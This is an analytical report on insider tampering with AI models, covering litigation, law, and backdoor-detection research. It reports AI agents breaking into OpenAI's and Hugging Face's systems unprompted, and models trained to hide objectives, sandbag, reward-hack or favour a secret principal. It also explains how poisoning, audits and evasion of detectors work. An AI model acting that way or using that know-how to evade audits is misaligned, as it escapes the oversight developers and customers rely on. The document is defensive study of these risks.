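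The company also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources. In November it announced a further security drive with Cathedral, the start-up that had just broken into Anthropic, and raised its top reward for reporting a flaw to $172,000. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026) reproduces the post announcing both. Rewards of that size should attract more outside researchers, but they will do less to protect against insiders, whose access doesn't depend on a flaw.

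### AI agents as insiders

AI agents, as well as human staff, now have access to AI companies' systems. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. An agent that writes code may not be able to approve or deploy it, but it needs access to code repositories, and some of the code there presumably runs, filters and updates the models.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that organisations should treat AI agents as possible insiders. The US government usually defines an insider as someone with authorized access who does harm with it, intentionally or not. An AI agent can meet both conditions, but most official rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programs that vet and monitor employees may not cover AI. The memo is about government, where models already run on classified networks. It recommends testing agents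 in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and limiting the damage they can do if they evade both. These recommendations would apply equally well to an AI developer.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which seems too strong. The threat of prosecution deters human insiders but not AI agents. Agents also work faster, and many copies may share the same fault. But a company can test an agent thousands of times before trusting it and record everything it does, which it couldn't do with an employee. Pistillo and colleagues caution that much of the evidence comes from artificial tests, and that a model that misbehaves in them won't necessarily do so in real work.

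In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's own research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that they combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown software flaws and passwords or keys that had leaked online. Nobody has reported that the agents altered a model customers were using, but OpenAI had intended to confine them and failed to do so.

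As part of its response, OpenAI now uses AI to check code changes for vulnerabilities and to sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them. People remain responsible for high-impact decisions. This use of AI is probably necessary given the number of changes and alerts, but it could allow a single tampered model to write a change, review it and assess any alert it triggers.

### Company promises and legal duties

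Company policies have sometimes left out the most dangerous insiders. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it required two people to authorize access to weights, but its policy did not require the protections to withstand "sophisticated insiders", people who had or could request lasting access to the systems that process weights. By excluding them, Anthropic acknowledged that a company can meet its published standard without being secure against the staff who run its models. It has since revised the policy.

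California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Developers must also describe how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will evade oversight. The law sets no minimum level of security, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework.

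The scope of the duty depends on what "unreleased" means. If it means weights that the company hasn't published for download, the duty covers the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. If it means models that haven't yet launched, the duty ends at launch, when the update channel comes into use. Under either reading the clause covers only weights, not edits to a system prompt. The duty to report incidents is narrower still. Unauthorized modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident under the law if it results in death or injury, so a company that found a secret loyalty before it hurt anyone might not have to report it on that ground.

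The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to protect a model until they publish its weights or delete them. To address insider threats, they should run background checks on people who could gain read or write access to the weights, look for signs of tampering in training data, and guard against sabotage by the models themselves.

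Neither text directly addresses a chief executive who uses the normal process for a hidden purpose. If the company's rules allow him to order an update, his lawyers could argue that it was authorized. An employee who objected might then be the only obstacle. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, but only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks, so an engineer who just carries out updates may not qualify.

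## What courts have heard about the power to change a product after delivery

In 2026 two American courts heard evidence about whether an AI company could tamper with a model a customer was already using. The Pentagon claimed Anthropic might change or disable Claude during military operations, and Anthropic denied that it had any way to do so.

Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute, which began with a contract, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the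 secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two bans, arguing that Claude was not safe or reliable enough for either purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

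### The Pentagon's claim

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", the possibility that Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He thought the danger had grown during the contract talks because Anthropic insisted on its limits, criticised the department in the press and wanted a role in approving operations.

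Michael later explained this last charge. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. The Pentagon understandably objected, because an officer would have needed a company's permission to do something the law allowed. But refusing permission by phone would not have changed the model. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned one military use of Claude. He didn't identify anything that anyone did to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that the company didn't object to it.

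### How a new model reaches a classified network

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, replied in a sworn declaration. By his account, an update to the Pentagon's copy of Claude works like this:

1. Anthropic trains a complete new model and hands it to the department or to one of its main contractors.
2. The department and the cloud company that will run the model test it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
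3. The model goes into service only after they approve it, and the department controls when.
4. From then on the model stays the same. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what the department types into it.

To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement and repeat the same steps. The delivered model stays the same, so it can't drift. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block an answer. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

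Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which had an incentive to play down its own power. But the Pentagon, which controls the networks and was well placed to contradict him, offered no evidence that he was wrong. Its lawyers backed away from the claim about access to deployed models and relied on his description of the testing. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. The Pentagon had begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes but never claimed to have found any.

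This is the best public evidence that a customer can block a developer's access to the copies of a model that the customer runs. No one at Anthropic, including its chief executive, can change the Pentagon's copies of Claude overnight, even to repair them.

The arrangement also gives some of the power to whoever installs each approved model at the department or the cloud company. Presumably someone there can also edit the model's system prompt, and the court had no reason to ask how many people must approve such an edit. An officer who wanted the army's AI advisers to announce that a coup had succeeded would try to gain access there.

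The tests also don't guarantee that an approved model is clean. Lin found only that the Pentagon had not explained why its testing would miss hidden biases, not that the testing would catch them. Suppose the department tries 10,000 prompts on a new model, and a backdoor responds to one prompt in a million. The tests then have about a 1% chance of triggering the backdoor. If staff send the model a million prompts a day, they will trigger the backdoor about once a day.

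### Restrictions, later changes and withdrawal

Both sides talked about "control" of Claude, a word that covered three separate powers. Before delivering a model, a developer can train it to refuse certain work. The developer may also be able to change the model after delivery, or to take it away.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Customers can detect this kind of restriction fairly well by trying the model on the intended job before approving it. Lin found that the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons, by contrast, existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see whether the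 Pentagon obeyed.

The most alarming claim in Michael's memo was that Claude could be secretly changed after delivery, and this claim has the least support on classified networks. It would be more convincing about the commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic can change at any time. Some defence contractors supply products that contain Claude or that they built with its help. If a contractor's engineers use the hosted service to write code for a weapon, a tampered update could affect that code without the Pentagon having tested the update.

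Anthropic can refuse to renew a contract or supply newer models, but the copy it has delivered keeps working. That refusal would matter over several years, because the old model would fall behind. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, but the government cut off the service itself. Several agencies blocked Claude within days of Trump's order, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove it. Users of a hosted model have much less protection against withdrawal. In June 2026, they lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended it for everyone.

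### Why one designation fell and the other survived

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The first law, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it "or otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation he had made under this law. She concluded that Congress had meant covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about contract terms.

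She also found that the department had skipped steps the law requires, such as telling Congress which milder measures it had considered, and had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's conduct made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model the company was offering for cyber defence.

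Lin wrote that many defence technology vendors "could update their systems to attempt to introduce unwanted functions without detection". She objected that because so many companies could do this, it gave the Pentagon no reason to single out Anthropic.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the Trump administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable worry even if nobody at Anthropic would commit sabotage, since a commander needs to know beforehand whether a system will do what he asks. But the Pentagon could address it by buying from someone else. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the department could choose its contractors and objected only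 to the national security label.

That brief went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the second law. That law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, which covers "any person" and ends its list of dangerous acts with "or otherwise manipulate". In April the judges had refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed one company's financial losses against interference in military purchasing during a war.

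On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes this definition in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Under the definition, a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to decline certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on what the company does, whatever its motives.

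Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the department considered authorized. A company can do that while it trains the next model, without access to the copies already in use. So although the department won, the ruling is poor evidence for the memo's claim that Anthropic could interfere in the middle of an operation.

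Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the difference between the two laws, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the law she applied. But the judges also viewed the dispute differently. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, Lin saw illegal retaliation for criticism, whereas the majority saw a contract dispute and found no link between the ban and Anthropic's advocacy. The majority also accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of a slow review of every system that used Claude.

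Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and would have limited the law to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms that the department finds too restrictive.

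Her distinction between open and hidden restrictions seems more useful for AI security than the majority's definition, which covers both. A customer can test for a published limit, bargain over it or choose another supplier, but it can't do any of this about a backdoor it doesn't know exists. The majority's definition might even discourage disclosure, because a company that describes its restrictions gives the government grounds for a designation.

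The lawyers in the National Law Review suggest that any developer able to push software updates could now count as a risk, because an update might "manipulate" the product. The court did not decide this. If the lawyers are right, the label could apply to nearly every software supplier, including those that use updates only to fix faults.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to the petition as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November and that the court had not announced a decision by then. Two days later Michael called Anthropic a supply chain risk again, this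 time on television. In the remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he blamed the company's terms of service, which he said ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He did not repeat the claim that Anthropic might secretly change the model.

### When a government orders the change

The Pentagon worried that a supplier could change its product without permission, but a government can also force a supplier to change its product against its will. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with something close to this at a meeting on 24 February 2026. He said that if the company kept its two bans, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Lin noted that the threat fitted badly with the designation, since the Act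 would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide how far the Act reaches. Deleting two clauses from the contract would not have changed Claude's training. If Claude still refused the work because of that training, the government would have needed Anthropic's engineers to train a different model, and it is unclear whether the Act could make them do it.

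The best-known attempt to compel a company to write new software concerned a single phone. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that the husband had used for work. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed increasing delays between guesses. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help the FBI get past these protections. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to exercise their other powers.

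Her order proposed that Apple write a version of the phone's software without the erasure and the delays, so that a computer could try every passcode. Apple would also have had to sign it, because iPhones accept only system software with Apple's digital signature. The order required the software to work only on that phone, and allowed Apple to suggest another method.

Apple refused. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and argued that the Act did not give judges this power and that forcing a company to write code violated its freedom of speech. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, warned that the government could next demand software that turned on a phone's microphone without the owner's knowledge. The Justice Department insisted that it wanted to open only one phone. But in a footnote to one of its briefs, it mentioned that Apple could instead hand over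 its source code and signing key, which would have let the FBI write and sign the software itself.

The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it dropped the case. In Brooklyn, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, had already refused to make Apple extract data from an iPhone in a drug case, ruling that the Act did not authorize such an order. Neither magistrate judge's decision binds other courts, and no appeals court has settled whether a judge can force a company to write and sign software.

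In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 expressly allows the home secretary to give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants. This can include removing encryption the company has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal that the notice exists without the home secretary's permission.

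In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice. It reportedly demanded access to the backups of users anywhere in the world who turned on Advanced Data Protection, an option that prevents even Apple from reading them. Apple stopped offering the option in Britain and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April the tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep the case's existence secret. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced in August that Britain had agreed to withdraw its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the government had issued a new notice, limited to British users.

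Apple's decision took a protection away from British users, but they could see that it was gone. A company that obeyed such a notice in full could have left the option on the screen while secretly weakening the protection. Amendments passed in 2024 also let the government require some companies to tell it in advance about changes that could hinder surveillance. The amendments bar companies from making such changes while a disputed notice is under review, so the government can hold back a security update as well as demand a harmful one.

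### What this means for AI suppliers

The Apple cases are imperfect precedents. The FBI already had the phone and wanted software for that device alone, and the British notices are about access to data. No court is publicly known to have ordered an AI company to change its model's opinions or advice, or whose interests the model serves.

A hosted model would be easier to change than an iPhone because the developer needs neither the user's device nor a signed file. The developer could add a sentence to the system prompt for one suspect, or for every user in one country.

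One of Apple's best arguments, the burden of complying, would be weaker for an AI company ordered to edit a prompt. American judges applying the All Writs Act consider how great a burden an order would place on the company. Apple could cite weeks of work by a team of engineers. Retraining a model would also involve serious expense, but editing a prompt takes a few minutes. A company may therefore struggle to resist orders on grounds of burden when they target the layers of its product that are easiest to change, though it could still make the free speech argument.

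The British law applies to "telecommunications operators". Parliament defined the term broadly, but no public ruling has decided whether it covers a company that offers a chatbot. If it does, a notice under the law might require the company to be able to copy a suspect's conversations. A notice that made the chatbot praise the government would be much harder to justify, because these notices exist to support surveillance warrants.

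Internal safeguards do little against a valid court order. A rule that three people must approve each change will stop a rogue engineer, but if a judge orders the company to make a change, all three have a legal reason to approve it. The company's main protection is its right to contest the order, which Apple used in both countries. A state-owned developer, like the one in the scenario of a president who controls the models his ministries use, would have no reason to go to court.

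If the US government ordered an American developer to put a hidden change into its next release, a foreign ministry that hosts its own copy of the model could keep the old version. But the order might be secret, so the ministry would have to suspect the change before installing the release.

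## Experiments on detecting a tampered model

An attacker may need to poison very little training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic researchers planted a simple backdoor with about 250 malicious documents, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Larger models usually learn from more text, so the same 250 documents are a smaller share of it. If a developer collected 100 million documents and its staff read 10,000 of them at random, they would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones picked up malicious behaviour from poisoned data faster.

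The largest commercial models are much bigger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure to them is an extrapolation. A secret loyalty would probably take far more data than a simple backdoor. But a developer can't count on filtering out every poisoned document, so it also needs ways to examine the finished model. A company's own auditors can study the model's training data and weights, whereas most customers see only its answers.

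### Searching the training data and the weights

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and trained it further to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* notes that asking the model directly did not work under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, could reveal the objective.

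The teams knew there was something to find, an advantage that a company's auditors usually lack. The game also included no untampered models, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so researchers have since had AI agents play it instead. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved Anthropic's game 13% of the time and tended to stick to its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

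Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of models, 56 in total, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, varying how they taught the behaviour and how they trained the model not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

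The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the most useful tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the suspect's internal activity did worse than this one. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect. The average across tools was 51% for the easiest group of suspects and 22% for the hardest, where no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. A developer that suspects tampering cannot know which group its own model resembles.

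Looking inside the model helped so little partly because the investigator wasted good evidence. One suspect model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might do better with the same tools.

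In one of the successes, the suspect gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation. When a tool made the suspect write the user's side of the conversation as well, the suspect invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

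Checking the training data can catch tampering before it reaches the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger) found that audits of a model's answers missed a narrow loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model was loyal to, while checks of the training data found it. In the data checks, an AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was.

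Those counts are very small, and even 3% is a high proportion of poisoned data. A random sample of 100 from the imaginary collection of 100 million documents would almost certainly include none of the 250. The monitor would have to read every document, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000, staff would have 10,000 false alarms to review. The check also requires the data the company actually used, which an insider may have deleted.

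An auditor sometimes has only the finished weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a backdoor is a rule the model has learned, not malicious code that a malware scanner could find. The company's scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then looks for recurring patterns and uses them to reconstruct possible triggers. AI News reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also works best on fixed outputs, according to The Hacker News (2026), so it would be less suited to a backdoor that writes a different faulty login check each time.

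### Comparing a new release with the last approved one

An auditor who has the last approved version can focus on what has changed since then. This is easy for a system prompt, because a text comparison would show the added sentence about the contractor and anyone could read it. An update to the weights may change billions of numbers slightly, and the auditor has to turn those differences into something a person can interpret.

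In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several ways to detect tampering by comparing the old and new versions of a model. They used a model with 4 billion parameters and gave it five backdoors, one of which made it mention whales whenever a certain string appeared in the prompt. Some of the methods subtract the old weights from the new ones, while others compare the two versions' internal activity or the probabilities they assign to each next word. Each method produces ranked lists of words associated with the change. If "whale" is near the top, the auditor has a clue to the backdoor without having seen the trigger.

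The best method, which compared weights, put a revealing word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings, which covered all five backdoors and included versions the researchers had made harder to find. But the researchers knew which word to look for. A real auditor would have to read many lists, most of them full of unrelated words, and recognise the suspicious one. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore call their score a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector.

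They also trained a harmless twin for each backdoored model, using the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The twins exposed two false leads. One method, for example, ranked the trigger highly in the backdoored model but just as highly in the harmless twin, so it had found a string the model had learned to recognize, whether or not the string did anything. Petrowitsch and colleagues believe that nobody had tested these comparison methods against such controls before, which is a reason for caution about earlier successes.

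A real update would be harder to audit. The extra training in this experiment taught the model little besides the backdoor, whereas OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several adjustments, each of which would have left its own traces. Comparison also works only when the new version was made by training the old one further. If the company trains its next model from scratch, the two sets of weights don't correspond, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

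Comparison also depends on the old version being clean. If both versions contain the same loyalty, the comparison won't show it. A company that had approved a tampered model years earlier could compare every later update with its predecessor and never find the loyalty.

*Lazare, veni foras*, published by Microsoft researchers in November 2026, shows that very small edits to a model's weights can plant a backdoor, and suggests that comparing the model with its original can expose them. Without an original to compare, defences built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the altered test models and 9.7% of the clean ones. If a company used such a scanner on 1,000 models, one of them altered, it should expect about 97 false alarms and a 9% chance of missing the altered model.

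According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says that reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft recommends comparing a model with its original weights before it goes into service and again after every update. For this to help against an insider, a company has to keep the approved copy where the people who push updates can't alter it. Otherwise an insider could change both copies to match.

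Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, thought the warning about "sleeper agents" went further than the evidence supported. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he said that Microsoft's article on using AI agents as auditors gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". The paper does give rates for its test models, so his complaint applies more to the article. But those rates aren't operational, because the researchers made the altered models themselves. Nobody has published an operational rate, which would require scanning the models that companies release, over months, and counting how many alarms were justified. Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits doesn't prove a scanner would catch an edit that an attacker had designed to evade it.

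Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to evade their own detection methods, and each method failed against some form of evasion. The tricks that hid the backdoor from weight comparison did not hide it from methods that compared activity or output, and vice versa. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of method, though an attacker who expected this could try to defeat both at once.

### Judging a model by its answers

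Customers of a hosted model can question it, or compare its answers with ones they saved earlier.

Questioning the model worked badly in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, which tested five techniques, including direct questions and starting the model's reply for it. None revealed the loyalty to an auditor who didn't know who the principal was, even if the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty. When the auditor did know the principal, the best technique succeeded in five of 30 attempts (17%) on one model. An automated auditing tool did no better without the principal's name.

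Giving the automated tool both the principal and the circumstances led instead to false alarms. It got loyal-looking answers from the smallest tampered model in 40% of 20 conversations, and from the untampered version of the same model in 70%. Anyone who accuses a developer based on a few damning transcripts therefore needs to show that an untampered model wouldn't have produced them too.

An auditor who doesn't know the principal could try every plausible one. Banerjee counts about 25 principals who deserve close attention. Testing each in 100 circumstances, with 20 conversations per circumstance, would take 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger call this kind of search prohibitively expensive, but a large developer could probably afford 50,000 conversations. With Banerjee's longer list of up to 2,000 insiders and 1,000 possible circumstances, the search would take 40 million.

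Finding out whether a model has changed at all is easier, since this doesn't require a theory about who tampered with it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers from a service and from a copy of the model they trusted, then tested whether the two sets could have come from the same model. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, their test had a median 77% chance of detecting the alterations they tried. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and the answers from 11 of them did not match those of the weights Meta had published.

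None of this implies sabotage. A provider may store the weights less precisely to save money, which changes the answers a little. The researchers also had a trusted copy because Meta publishes its weights. A ChatGPT customer has no such copy and can only compare today's answers with those saved earlier. OpenAI often has legitimate reasons to change the model in between.

Smaller changes in a model's behavior take more answers to detect. Suppose a model used to recommend one of two equally good suppliers half the time, and after an update recommends it 60% of the time. A customer who wants an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 390 answers from before the update and 390 from after. If the new figure is 55%, the customer needs nearly 1,600 of each. A customer who ran such a test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

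Collecting more answers doesn't help if the change depends on a trigger that the tests never include. When Su and colleagues hid a triggered instruction in a prompt, their ordinary tests found no difference. A provider that recognised the tester's account could also send it the old model and everyone else the new one, as the Notepad++ attackers left most users with the genuine program. Cryptographic proof of which model is running would address this more directly, but the provider has to supply it.

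### Tests against an attacker who adapts

Most of these experiments tested a detector on a model that had not been designed to beat it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), however, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their partners had a red team prepare models to fool a blue team of investigators. A sandbagging model hides what it can do, as a secretly loyal model might with everyone except its principal.

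The red team made five models, two of which sandbagged in some tests. It could give any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. After 160 hours of combined work, the blue team had identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three innocent models. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

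In an earlier trial, when the red team had made only a token effort, the blue team's simpler methods mostly worked, although the team missed one sandbagger. The contrast suggests that tests against attackers who don't adapt overstate how well detection works, but not by how much. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

The models were also small by commercial standards. Lamerton and Roger's largest had 32 billion parameters, while AuditBench and the sandbagging game mainly used a model with 70 billion. A more capable model might conceal a loyalty better, but the AI agents investigating it would also be more capable. None of these experiments show which effect is larger.

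Taylor and colleagues had more success removing the sandbagging than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored every sandbagging model's full performance. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so the method was unreliable as a detector. But a developer could train all its models this way before testing them, without knowing which ones an attacker had altered, and Taylor and colleagues recommend doing so for now. It is harder to see how to train away a secret loyalty. An examiner who suspects sandbagging on a mathematics test can tell which answers are correct, but someone trying to remove an unknown loyalty would have to guess whom the model favours and when.

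## Engineering designs that limit what one person or attacker can push

Auditors can't reliably detect tampering by examining a model, so developers also need ways to keep unapproved changes from reaching users. Most of the designs come from ordinary software, where engineers have long had to protect updates from dishonest staff and attackers with stolen passwords. The backdoored coding assistant, which writes a faulty login check when a certain contractor's name appears, is a convenient example for showing what each design can do.

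### Signing a model

Digital signatures use a pair of matching keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make a signature for a particular file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the file. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to do this for AI models, which they developed with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body:

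1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's bundle, including the weights, the configuration files and the settings for splitting text into pieces.
2. It writes all the hashes into one list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The recipient's program computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

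If an attacker replaces one file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if the attacker corrects the manifest too, the signature is no longer valid. The signature covers the whole bundle, which helps because researchers have planted backdoors in chat templates without touching the weights, and a signature on the weights alone would have missed them. But the recipient has to check the signature and know whose to expect, because someone who redistributes an altered model under a new name can sign it with a valid key.

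OpenSSF argues that signing matters particularly for AI because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, and someone could swap the model during the handoff. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing the saved weights at each stage of development, then checking periodically that the deployed model still matches the approved hash. Ideally, hardware would do the checking, since an attacker who controls the server could otherwise make the server report the approved hash while running a different model.

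None of this works well during training, when the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A developer could keep a copy from each step, but a trillion one-byte weights saved 100,000 times would fill 100 petabytes. Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a major obstacle and call for research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

A signature proves who approved a model, not how it behaves. If poisoned data taught the coding assistant its faulty login check before approval, the developer will sign the backdoored model, just as SolarWinds signed its tampered update. Maruseac and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they plan to let signed bundles include details such as training data sources, which would help an investigator but wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

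Adding a sentence to the system prompt would also leave the signature valid, unless the developer included the prompt and filters in the signed bundle. The developer would then have to sign the bundle again after every edit to either one.

People who use a hosted model can't check a signature, because they receive only the model's answers, not its files. In a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif writes that no production system gives each answer a signature that ties it to a particular version of the model.

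### Separate keys for separate jobs

If a developer signs everything with one key, anyone who steals it can approve anything. The Update Framework, a 2009 design for software updates, limits the damage by dividing signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The table is based on The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*.

| Role | What its keys sign | What this helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
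| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many must sign | A stolen key remaining valid after the theft comes to light |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of approved files | Installation of an unapproved file |
| Snapshot | A record of which lists of files belong together | Mixtures of old and new parts that were never released together |
| Timestamp | A frequent statement of which snapshot is the latest | Users staying on an old version without knowing it |

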